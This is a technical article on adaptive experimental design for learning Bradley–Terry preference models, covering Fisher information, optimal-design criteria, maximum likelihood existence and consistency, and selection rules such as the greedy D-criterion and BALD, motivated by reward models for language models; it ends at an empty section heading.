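# Adaptive experimental design for learning human preference models, and the consistency of maximum likelihood estimation

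## Pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and maximum likelihood

A preference model is a statistical model of how people choose between options. To build one, a researcher collects comparisons, in each of which a person (a rater) sees two options and reports which one they prefer. The researcher then estimates a numerical score for each option, usually by maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Adaptive experimental design uses the answers so far to decide which pair to show next, in the hope of learning the scores from fewer comparisons. The standard proof that maximum likelihood finds the true scores assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier answers, and an adaptive design violates that assumption.

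Much of the current interest comes from language models, whose developers collect comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a score. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good answers written by people, then has it produce several responses to each of many prompts and asks raters which they prefer. To make the reward model, the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with a small one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters by gradient descent so that preferred responses get higher numbers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

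Collecting human judgments is expensive compared with generating responses. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller data contract at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. Some projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but still reduce the answer to a binary choice before training. Each judgment then yields at most one bit, so the experimenter has to decide which pairs are worth paying raters to compare.

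### The model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model at the end of the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each item i has a score uᵢ, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference of the two scores:

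P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so the difference between two items' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. A difference of 0 means an even choice, and a difference of 1 means that the higher-scoring item wins about 73% of the time. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain. If raters prefer A to B at two to one, and B to C at three to one, they must prefer A to C at six to one. This is a strong assumption about people, but it makes the model compact. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and 99 numbers determine the probabilities for all of them.

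The main alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal cumulative distribution function. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fits are usually very similar in practice. The logistic function has simpler derivatives, which will matter below.

Separate scores are no use for a response that no rater has seen. The remedy is to describe each option by a feature vector x and to make the score linear in it, θᵀx, with one unknown parameter vector θ for all options. Let z be the feature difference, the first option's vector minus the second's. Then

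P(first option wins) = σ(θᵀz),

which is ordinary logistic regression on z, without an intercept. The model with separate items is a special case: give item i a vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere, and θ becomes the list of scores. For a reward model, x can be the language model's last hidden layer. Liu and colleagues list its size as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models. In real training the earlier layers usually change as well, so the features move while θ is being learned. The linear theory describes the last layer with the rest held still, and it is to this layer that Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it.

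### The likelihood and the information in one comparison

Suppose there are n comparisons with independent answers. Let yₖ be 1 if the rater picks the first option in comparison k and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ = σ(θᵀzₖ). The log-likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σₖ [ yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ) ] = Σₖ [ yₖ θᵀzₖ − log(1 + exp(θᵀzₖ)) ].

The derivative of log(1 + exp(t)) is σ(t), and the derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)). Hence the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives are

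∇ℓ(θ) = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ) zₖ

∇²ℓ(θ) = − Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) zₖzₖᵀ.

Each comparison contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between the answer and the model's prediction. At the maximum, these contributions sum to zero. When each item has its own score, this means that each item's expected number of wins under the fitted scores equals its actual number of wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates this result from earlier work.

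The second derivative is never positive in any direction, so ℓ is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum. The maximum has no closed-form solution and must be found iteratively. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, needed about 1,270 iterations with Zermelo's original algorithm and 12 with a rearranged version. This difference has some practical importance for adaptive designs, which have to repeat the fit after every answer or batch.

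The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the data can determine θ. By definition it is the covariance matrix of the gradient at the true parameter. For a single comparison the gradient is (y − p)z, and since y is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). The information of one comparison is therefore

I = p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

The same expression appears, with a minus sign, in the second derivative, and it does not contain the answer y. For any assumed θ, we can therefore calculate how much information a comparison would contribute before anyone answers it. However, p depends on the unknown θ. The information from independent comparisons adds up.

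The factor p(1 − p) falls off quickly as a pair becomes lopsided:

| Chance that the better option wins | Score gap | Weight p(1 − p) | Comparisons needed to match one even pair, for the same z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | about 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | about 25 |

Shen and colleagues illustrate the point with chess. A game between a world champion and a beginner gives little information about the strength of either player, because the champion would win over a wide range of possible strength scores.

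The best pair also depends on the matrix zzᵀ, so it is not always the closest one. This matrix has rank one, so a comparison carries information about θ only along the direction z, and the matrix's size grows with the square of the length of z. An even pair whose z has length 1 contributes 0.25 in its direction, while a pair at p = 0.9 whose z is twice as long contributes 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 in its own. Exactly even pairs help to fix the direction of θ but carry no information about its length, which measures how decisive the raters' preferences are. If p = 0.5 then θᵀz = 0, so multiplying θ by any constant leaves the prediction for that pair unchanged. A design criterion is a rule for trading off these considerations, which turns the information matrix into one number to improve.

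### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, so the probabilities and the likelihood stay the same. Comparisons can therefore determine the scores only up to an additive constant. The usual convention is to make the scores sum to zero or to set one item's score to zero. Lambert notes the same freedom in reward models, where a reward of 3.2 has meaning only relative to the reward of another response.

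With linear scores, the same freedom appears as directions of θ about which the comparisons give no information. A constant feature cancels out of every z, as does any feature that depends only on the prompt, as long as both responses answer the same prompt. If the responses in every pair have equal length, the data give no information about the coefficient of length. In all these cases the information matrix is singular, with exactly zero accumulated information in some direction. For separate items, this always happens in the direction that raises all scores equally. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, exclude that direction and use the smallest remaining eigenvalue, which measures the information in the least explored direction. It is positive as long as the comparisons link all the items, directly or through others. If the items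 fall into two groups that no comparison connects, the relative level of the groups remains unknown, however many answers are collected.

### When no finite estimate exists

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) may not exist, even after a convention has removed the free constant from the scores. Suppose two items are compared three times and the first wins every time. If u is the first item's score minus the second's, the likelihood is σ(u)³, which is 0.39 at u = 1, 0.68 at u = 2 and 0.98 at u = 5. It keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so no finite u maximises it. One item wins all three comparisons a quarter of the time if the two are evenly matched, and 73% of the time if one has a 0.9 probability of winning each comparison.

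L. R. Ford Jr. showed in 1957 that, for any number of items, a finite and unique MLE exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same whichever of the usual linear constraints fixes the free constant. The condition fails if one item is undefeated, or if a group of items has never lost to any of the remaining items. Butler and Whelan show which fitted probabilities the data still determine in such cases. If a chain of wins leads from i to j and another leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the probability is exactly 1, and if there is no chain in either direction, it is arbitrary.

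Ford's condition is related to what statisticians call separation in logistic regression, and in that form it also covers linear scores. Suppose some vector b has bᵀz ≥ 0 in every comparison that the first option won and bᵀz ≤ 0 in every one it lost, with at least one of these inequalities strict. Then moving θ any distance along b makes none of the observed answers less probable and at least one more probable, so there is no finite MLE. This is normal early on when there are many features. If the feature differences collected so far are linearly independent, such a b exists for any pattern of answers. A reward model with 4,096 features in its last layer can therefore still have no finite MLE for that layer after 4,096 comparisons.

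Bong and Rinaldo give a sufficient condition for having enough comparisons when there are m separate items and the pairs are chosen in advance. If the total information in the least explored direction is at least 2 log m, the probability that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√m. For 100 items, the threshold is about 9.2 and the failure probability is at most 20%. For 10,000 items, the threshold is about 18.4 and the failure probability is at most 2%. Extra information in other directions does not help to meet the threshold.

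In practice people avoid the problem by changing what they maximise or by restricting the parameters. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared parameters from the log-likelihood. In the 3–0 example, subtracting u²/2 gives a finite gap of 0.88, or a winning probability of 0.71. Newman prefers a prior distribution on the scores that amounts to giving each item two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Ford's condition then holds because every item has both beaten and lost to that opponent, and the 3–0 record gives a gap of about 1.81, or a winning probability of 0.86. Parameters can also be restricted to a bounded set. If |u| ≤ 2, the estimate is on the boundary, at u = 2, which gives a winning probability of 0.88.

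With three comparisons, the estimate is 0.71, 0.86 or 0.88, depending mostly on the remedy. The influence of a fixed penalty or prior fades as real comparisons accumulate, but a bound that excludes the true parameter continues to distort the estimate. Much of the theory still assumes a known bound because it keeps all the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Bong and Rinaldo object that in many applications nobody knows what the bound should be.

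### Consistency and asymptotic normality with independent data

Let θ\* be the true parameter and θ̂ₙ the maximum likelihood estimate after n comparisons. The estimator is consistent if θ̂ₙ converges to θ\* as n grows. Weak consistency means that the probability of an error larger than any given positive size goes to zero. Strong consistency means that θ̂ₙ converges to θ\* with probability one.

Consistency has a short proof when the data are independent. Suppose that the pairs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, that their feature differences cover every direction of the parameter space, and that the raters follow the model. By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood divided by n converges, for each θ, to its expected value. That expected value is highest only at θ\*, because only the true probabilities maximize it and any other θ would give different probabilities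 for some of the pairs. The functions are concave, so their maximizers converge too, and the MLE is strongly consistent.

A second result says how large the remaining error is. Near θ\* the gradient is almost linear, and at the MLE it is zero, which gives

θ̂ₙ − θ\* ≈ (nI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*),

where I is now the average information per comparison. The gradient on the right is a sum of n independent terms (yₖ − pₖ)zₖ, each with mean zero, and their total covariance is nI. By the central limit theorem the sum is approximately normal, and therefore

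√n (θ̂ₙ − θ\*) → N(0, I⁻¹) in distribution.

By asymptotic normality, the maximum likelihood estimate from many comparisons is roughly normal around the true parameter, with a covariance matrix of roughly the inverse of the total information, [Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)zₖzₖᵀ]⁻¹. People who design comparisons care about the information matrix because making its inverse small makes the estimate precise.

Suppose two items are compared 100 times. If each is equally likely to win, the standard error of the estimated score gap is 1/√(100 × 0.25) = 0.2. If the stronger item wins with probability 0.9, the standard error is 0.33, and at 0.99 it is about 1. The last figure is somewhat doubtful, because in 37% of such experiments the weaker item wins no comparisons and the MLE is infinite. The normal approximation is useful only when the weaker item wins a reasonable number of comparisons.

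These results also assume that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows, so they do not cover a developer who keeps adding new items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory for this case. If each pair of m items is selected for comparison at random with the same probability, the largest error among all the scores still goes to zero as m grows, provided that this probability is at least of the order of (log m)/m. The comparisons need about the same probability to link all the items, so consistency requires few comparisons beyond those needed for linking.

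The analysis above relies mainly on the assumption of independence. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis implicitly assumes the choice of items to compare is unrelated to their scores. This holds for a fixed design, in which the comparisons are chosen without looking at the answers. In an adaptive design, zₖ is a function of y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, so the terms in the sums above are no longer independent, and the ordinary forms of the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem don't apply to them.

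## Choosing the next comparison by Fisher information

An adaptive design can use Fisher information to judge, before anyone pays for an answer, which pair would improve the estimate most. After n comparisons the total information is

M(θ) = Σₖ wₖ zₖzₖᵀ, where wₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ),

and one more comparison with feature difference z changes it to M + w zzᵀ. Since M⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimate, zᵀM⁻¹z approximates the variance of the estimated score difference between the two options in a pair. This quantity appears in most of the selection rules below.

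Another comparison never reduces the information in any direction. But two candidate pairs usually add information in different directions, so neither resulting Fisher information matrix is larger than the other in every direction. The experimenter therefore needs a design criterion to rank the candidates.

### Design criteria

Statisticians name the usual choices by letters:

| Criterion | What the experimenter does | What it guards against |
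|---|---|---|
| D | maximises det M | a large joint confidence region for θ |
| A | minimises trace M⁻¹ | a large average variance of the parameters |
| E | maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M | one direction of θ that the data barely determine |
| G | minimises the largest zᵀM⁻¹z over all pairs of interest | a poor estimate of the score difference for some pair |

The criteria can rank designs very differently. Suppose one design gives an information matrix with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and another gives one with eigenvalues 1 and 1. Both determinants are 1, so the designs tie under D-optimality. The second design is much better under A-optimality, because the trace of the inverse matrix is 2 rather than 10.1, and under E-optimality, because the smallest eigenvalue is 1 rather than 0.1.

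An advantage of the D-criterion is that its ranking of designs does not depend on the features' units. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 changes the determinant by the same factor for every design. The rankings under the A- and E-criteria can change, which is awkward for a reward model because its last-layer features have no natural units. Shen and colleagues instead recommend D-optimality because it does not require inverting the information matrix, as the A-criterion does, or specifying in advance which predictions matter, as the G-criterion does. Avoiding the inversion matters little when choosing one pair at a time, because the fastest way to calculate the D-criterion then uses M⁻¹ anyway.

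If a design is defined by the share of comparisons each pair gets, then in linear regression the D-optimal design, which has the largest determinant, is also G-optimal, meaning it has the smallest worst-case prediction variance. This is the Kiefer–Wolfowitz equivalence theorem. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this result, computing a D-optimal design to control the worst-case variance over a possibly infinite set of questions. In the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem applies to w zᵀM⁻¹z, which is the variance of the predicted winning probability divided by the variance of a single answer, but not to the variance of the score difference.

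None of the four criteria directly measures whether the data are enough to tell which option is better. The order is much less certain when the estimated gap is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.5 than when it is 3 with a standard error of 1, even though the standard error is smaller. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) therefore proposes dividing each estimated gap by its standard deviation and choosing the question that makes the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding the denominator |zᵀθ\*|, the size of the true score gap, to the G-criterion. This gives more weight to close pairs, whose order takes a more precise estimate to determine.

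### The best design depends on the unknown parameter

All of these criteria contain the weights p(1 − p), which depend on θ, so finding the best comparisons for estimating θ requires already knowing θ. This problem does not arise in linear regression with constant noise, because the information matrix contains only the design points.

The harm done by a wrong guess about the scores varies. Suppose items A and B have equal scores. If C has the same score, the D-optimal design gives each of the three pairs a third of the comparisons. If C's score is 2 higher, the optimal shares are 44% for A–B and 28% for each of the other pairs, and they approach 50%, 25% and 25% as C's score rises further. A bad guess about C would do little harm here. With many items or features, and scores that differ widely, a wrong guess can concentrate the comparisons on pairs whose outcome is nearly certain.

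A design is locally optimal if it is best only for parameters near an assumed value. *Adaptive Designs for Optimal Observed Fisher Information* (Lane, 2017) describes two common ways of using such designs. The experimenter can fix a guess at the start and keep the design it implies, or can re-estimate θ after each round and plug in the latest estimate, an idea that dates back at least to Box and Hunter (1965). An early estimate from a few noisy answers can be worse than a sensible prior guess, and Lane reports that in earlier simulation studies a fixed guess often did better in small and moderate samples. In those studies, updating needed more data to catch up when the guess was better.

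### The greedy information rule

The rule uses the latest estimate to choose the next comparison, without planning further ahead. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) formulates it for a broad class of criteria. For comparisons, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect answers to a starting set of comparisons whose total information matrix is nonsingular. With separate items, the pairs must link all the items. With d features, at least d comparisons are necessary.
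2. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ from all the answers so far.
3. For each candidate pair, calculate p̂ = σ(θ̂ᵀz) and the value the criterion would have if that pair joined the data. Evaluate the whole information matrix at θ̂, including the contributions of earlier comparisons.
4. Ask a rater about the pair with the best value.
5. Add the answer to the data and return to step 2. Stop when the budget runs out or the estimated error is small enough.

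For step 5, Li and Zhao suggest stopping once the trace of M⁻¹, which estimates the mean squared error of θ̂, falls below a chosen threshold. They also restrict θ to a bounded set, which guarantees that step 2 has an estimate. A nonsingular information matrix doesn't guarantee this, because a chain of single comparisons can link all the items and make the matrix nonsingular without meeting Ford's condition. Step 1 also takes a lot of work in a reward model with thousands of features. A ridge penalty, equivalent to a normal prior on θ, helps with both problems by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to M. This makes M invertible from the start, but early choices then depend heavily on the prior and tend to favour pairs with large feature differences.

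With the D-criterion, step 3 has a simple form. Let M be the current information matrix and w = p̂(1 − p̂). Factoring out M gives

det(M + w zzᵀ) = det(M) · det(I + w M⁻¹zzᵀ).

The matrix w M⁻¹zzᵀ has rank one. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is w zᵀM⁻¹z, because multiplying M⁻¹z by this matrix returns M⁻¹z times that number. The second determinant is therefore 1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z, and

det(M + w zzᵀ) = det(M) · (1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z).

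The pair that increases the determinant most is the one with the largest D-score,

p̂(1 − p̂) · zᵀM⁻¹z.

The first factor in the D-score is the variance of the rater's answer at the current estimate, and the second is the uncertainty about the score difference. A pair gets a high D-score if the rater's answer is hard to predict and the existing data leave the score difference uncertain. Comparing an item with itself gives z = 0, so its D-score is zero.

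For the A-criterion, Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the reduction in the trace of M⁻¹ as w zᵀM⁻²z / (1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z). The slides also offer w zᵀM⁻¹z as a stand-in for the E-criterion. But that is the D-score, so it always selects the same pair as the D-criterion and gives no extra weight to the least explored direction.

The slides also show that when a single ability is unknown and the difficulty of each test question is known, the most informative question is the one with a 50% chance of a correct answer. The uncertainty factor is then the same for all questions, so only p(1 − p) matters. An example with three items is enough to show that this is no longer true with several parameters.

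### An example with three items

Suppose items A, B and C have current scores 0, 0 and 2, and raters have compared A with B once and B with C once. These scores come from a prior guess or a penalised fit, because two answers cannot produce a finite maximum likelihood estimate here. To remove the free constant, we use the A–B gap and the B–C gap as the two parameters. Then z is (1, 0) for A–B, (0, 1) for B–C and (1, 1) for A–C, because the A–C gap is the sum of the other two.

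The weight is 0.25 for A–B. A gap of 2 means a winning probability of 0.88, so the weight is 0.105 for both pairs involving C. So M is diagonal with entries 0.25 and 0.105, and M⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 4 and 9.52.

| Pair | Chance that the better item wins | Weight w | Variance zᵀM⁻¹z | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 50% | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| A–C | 88% | 0.105 | 13.52 | 1.42 |
| B–C | 88% | 0.105 | 9.52 | 1.00 |

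The rule picks A–C, although A–B is the pair nearest to 50:50. No rater has compared A with C directly, so the estimate of their gap contains the errors of both earlier comparisons. This extra uncertainty more than offsets the pair's low weight. The A–B and B–C scores are exactly 1 because each gap is estimated from a single comparison, and its variance of 1/w cancels the weight w. For the same reason, A–C would still come first if C were much further ahead, though with a gap of 5 its D-score would be only 1.03.

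A–C is also the best next comparison under the other criteria. With scores that sum to zero, the trace of M⁻¹ falls from 9.0 to 4.8 after A–C, 5.8 after B–C and 7.7 after A–B. In the same order, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue rises from 0.14 to 0.31, 0.23 and 0.15, and the largest variance of any score difference falls from 13.5 to 5.6, 8.8 and 11.5. All three criteria rank B–C second and A–B third, while the D-criterion ties them for second.

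If the estimated scores stayed the same after the A–C answer, the D-scores would become 0.83 for A–B and 0.59 for the other two pairs, and the rule would select A–B next. In practice, the answer also changes the estimated scores. A surprising win for A would lower C's estimated score, so the pairs with C would be more evenly matched and their weights would rise.

### Wynn's algorithm

The D-optimal version of the greedy rule grew out of an algorithm that Henry Wynn published in 1970 for linear regression. Wynn's algorithm repeatedly adds the design point with the largest prediction variance, and the shares of the different points approach a D-optimal design. It can run before the experiment starts because the information matrix in linear regression does not depend on θ. In models such as logistic regression the matrix does depend on θ, so the adaptive version re-estimates θ at each step and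 uses the latest estimate in the matrix. For comparisons, this is the rule derived above. *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response* (Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe, 2019) shows that the resulting maximum likelihood estimates are strongly consistent if the design points and the parameters lie in compact sets.

They describe the design by the average information per comparison, M/n. When a new comparison arrives, the old average gets weight n/(n + 1) and the new pair's information gets weight 1/(n + 1), so each comparison changes the average less than the last. If the scores in the three-item example stayed at 0, 0 and 2, the pairs' shares of the comparisons would converge to the 44%, 28% and 28% given earlier.

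The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem also shows how far a design is from the optimum. With d free parameters, n times the largest D-score is at least d, and it equals d only when the design is D-optimal at the assumed θ. In the three-item example, n = 2, d = 2 and the largest D-score is 1.42. The product is 2.84, which is greater than 2, so the current design is not D-optimal.

This bound also limits how often the rule repeats a pair. If a pair already makes up a share s of the comparisons, n times its D-score is at most 1/s. Once s exceeds 1/d, this value is below the bound that the best candidate must reach, so the rule chooses another pair. With 100 items and 99 free parameters, the rule cannot next choose a pair that already makes up more than about 1% of the comparisons. The rule therefore explores to some extent without random choices, even though it looks only one step ahead.

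### Batches and computing cost

Raters usually work in parallel, so the experimenter has to choose many pairs before seeing any answers. Taking the pairs with the highest individual scores can waste money, because near-duplicates all score highly for the same reason. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, trace this problem to criteria that add up the scores of individual candidates. The log-determinant of the whole batch's information accounts for this overlap.

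Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a hard combinatorial problem, but the experimenter can build a good batch greedily, one pair at a time. A pair's information does not depend on the answer, so the experimenter can add its w zzᵀ to M immediately, rescore the candidates and choose the next pair, holding θ̂ at its current value. In the three-item example, this selects A–C and then A–B. Because gains in the log-determinant diminish as the batch grows, the greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. This guarantee takes θ̂ as given, so it does not cover the loss from using an outdated estimate.

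Shen and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They start as if every pair in the pool were in the batch, calculate how fast the determinant would change with each pair's weight, and keep the pairs with the highest rates. This requires only one pass, but two nearly identical pairs get nearly identical rates and can both enter the batch. They also compare a criterion that uses the determinant of the new batch's information alone with one, which they call past-aware, that adds the information from earlier comparisons. The greedy rule above is past-aware. Without earlier data or a prior, the information matrix of a batch with fewer pairs than parameters always has determinant zero.

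With k candidate pairs and d parameters, Li and Zhao show that evaluating the criterion afresh for every candidate takes on the order of kd³ operations per step. Their faster variant replaces the change in the criterion with its first-order approximation, which takes about kd² + d³ operations when each candidate's information matrix has rank one, as it does for comparisons. With 100 separate items there are 4,950 pairs and 99 parameters, so the count falls from about 4.8 billion to about 50 million. For the D-criterion, the approximation doesn't change which pair is chosen, because its first-order score, w zᵀM⁻¹z, ranks the pairs exactly as the full determinant does. Separate items reduce the computation further, because z has only two nonzero entries and zᵀM⁻¹z needs just a few entries of M⁻¹.

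The number of candidate pairs can be the larger problem. With 500 prompts and eight responses to each, 14,000 pairs share a prompt. If raters may also compare responses to different prompts, as Shen and colleagues allow, there are about 8 million pairs. An experimenter can score a random subset at each step, but may miss the best pair.

### Two meanings of expected information

In experimental design, "expected information" can mean either an average over the answers a rater might give at a fixed θ or an average over the experimenter's beliefs about θ.

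The first average is the standard definition of Fisher information. The alternative is the observed information, which is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood for the answers received. In general the two differ. In Lane's example, a model with gamma-distributed responses, the observed information from a response is proportional to that response, while the expected information does not depend on the responses or on θ. Lane uses the observed information from earlier rounds to correct the design of later ones.

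In the Bradley–Terry model, observed and expected information are equal for any θ and any list of comparisons, so no correction is needed. The second derivative of the log-likelihood does not depend on the answers, so averaging over them leaves it unchanged. Kirsch and Gal prove this equality for all generalized linear models of the logistic type, in which the score enters the log-likelihood directly. The equality does not hold for the Thurstone–Mosteller model, because its second derivative depends on the answers.

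The qualification "for any given θ" is needed because the answers still affect the calculated information by changing θ̂ and therefore every weight in M. In an adaptive design, the answers also determine which pairs are on the list.

The second average accounts for uncertainty about θ. The experimenter describes current beliefs about θ by a probability distribution and averages the criterion over it, instead of plugging in one estimate. In the three-item example, suppose the beliefs are normal, centred on the current scores, with covariance matrix M⁻¹. The average of p(1 − p) for A–B is then about 0.15, compared with the plug-in value of 0.25, because the true gap is probably not exactly zero. For A–C the average falls only from 0.105 to about 0.087. The plug-in rule therefore overestimates how informative pairs that look even will be.

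Bayesian experimental design starts from this second average. Azari Soufiani and colleagues define the ideal question as the one that gives the best posterior distribution on average over its possible answers. Because that average is hard to compute, they replace the posterior with a normal distribution whose inverse covariance is R + I, where R is the precision of the current beliefs and I is the Fisher information from the new question. They then evaluate the criterion at the most probable parameter value instead of computing the remaining average. With these simplifications, Bayesian D-optimality maximises det(R + I), and Bayesian E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of R + I. This is the greedy information rule with R in place of the information already collected.

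The model used by Azari Soufiani and colleagues also includes attributes of the people who answer, such as age. Each person ranks all the options, so the design chooses whom to ask next. The method extends to choosing pairs, and they point out that an earlier Bradley–Terry procedure by Pfeiffer and others is the special case that uses D-optimality to choose pairs.

### Other selection rules

Entropy sampling chooses the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, by maximising

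h(p̂) = −p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂).

This is largest at p̂ = 0.5, so the rule always picks the pair that looks most even and ignores both z and the data already collected. In the three-item example, it keeps picking A–B until the estimates change. It also gives the highest possible score to a comparison between two identical responses, which carries no information about θ. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) explains the general fault, which is that the rule does not distinguish uncertainty about the model from noise in the answers, which more data cannot remove.

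*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the name for a different quantity, the entropy of a language model's completions, −E[log p(y|x)], where x is a prompt and y is a completion. This entropy measures how varied the model's responses to a prompt are. It can help select prompts, but it does not show whether raters would find a particular pair hard to decide.

The same paper also measures how certain the model is about a preference. Shen and colleagues test a version of this rule that chooses the pair with the largest predicted score difference, |θ̂ᵀz|. It selects pairs with a low weight p̂(1 − p̂), which is nearly the opposite of entropy sampling. The rule may still suit a developer who cares more about finding very good responses than about estimating θ. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) combines the two ideas, filtering first by the language model's uncertainty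 and then by the difference in reward, and compares the result with random selection.

Another rule drops the weights from the D-criterion and maximises

det(Σₖ zₖzₖᵀ).

This rule would be D-optimality if the answers were numbers with constant noise. It does not depend on θ, the parameter being estimated, so the experimenter can choose all the comparisons in advance. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the rule to batches of paired trajectories, which are recorded runs of a learning agent, and the rater sees only the selected pairs. However, the rule does not distinguish comparisons with uncertain outcomes from those with nearly certain ones. If no score difference exceeds 2, the Fisher information weights lie between 0.105 and 0.25, and ignoring them does limited harm. If differences reach 5, the smallest weight is 0.0066, about 38 times smaller than the largest.

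Bayesian information gain, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), chooses the pair whose answer y should reduce uncertainty about θ the most. If H denotes entropy and D the data so far, the gain is

H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, y, z].

This requires a new posterior distribution for each possible answer to each candidate pair. Houlsby and colleagues avoid that by rewriting the same quantity in terms of the answer:

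H[y | z, D] − E_θ H[y | z, θ].

The first term is the entropy of the answer after averaging over beliefs about θ. The second is the average entropy that would remain if θ were known, which measures the noise in the rater's answers. A pair scores highly when plausible values of θ give confident but conflicting predictions. If the experimenter is certain that the two options are equally likely to be chosen, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero.

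Houlsby and colleagues apply the rule to preferences with a Gaussian process, a prior over score functions that does not assume they are linear. The likelihood depends only on the difference between two scores, so they can treat preference learning as classifying pairs. If a cumulative normal curve replaces the logistic one, the rule's first term has an exact closed form and the second has an approximate one.

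BALD is approximately the D-criterion when beliefs about θ are close to normal. The entropy of a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹ is −½ log det M plus a constant, so by the determinant formula above the gain from one comparison is about

½ log(1 + w zᵀM⁻¹z).

This formula increases with the D-score, so it ranks the pairs in the same order. Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation can be arbitrarily bad, especially when data are scarce. The approximation fails, for example, when the D-score is above 3, because the formula then gives more than one bit of information and a binary answer can provide at most one. Such scores are common when M is nearly singular.

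The three-item example shows how the rules differ. The BALD values use the logistic model and the normal beliefs described earlier. The row for the unweighted determinant gives zᵀV⁻¹z, where V is the sum of zzᵀ over the two comparisons already made.

| Rule | A–B | A–C | B–C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-score | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.00 | A–C |
| Entropy of the answer (bits) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | A–B |
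| Largest predicted difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | A–C or B–C |
| Unweighted determinant | 1 | 2 | 1 | A–C |
| BALD (bits) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | A–C |

The normal approximation would give 0.50, 0.64 and 0.50 bits for the last row. It identifies the best pair but overstates all three gains, and it does not show that B–C is more informative than A–B. The B–C gap is so uncertain that either item could plausibly be well ahead, and BALD accounts for this, unlike the plug-in score.

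A Bayesian design can also target the ranking rather than the exact scores. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, define three rules for doing this when teachers compare pupils' essays. Each rule looks one answer ahead. The first uses the expected change in the order of the essays, the second uses the expected fall in uncertainty about their ranks, and the third uses the expected spread of the scores relative to their uncertainty. Running a full posterior simulation for every possible answer would be slow, so the rules update only approximate means and variances. In their simulations, the third rule gave better rankings than a pairwise entropy rule at the highest noise level, but the entropy rule did best when noise was low or moderate.

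## Theorems on consistency when answers determine the design

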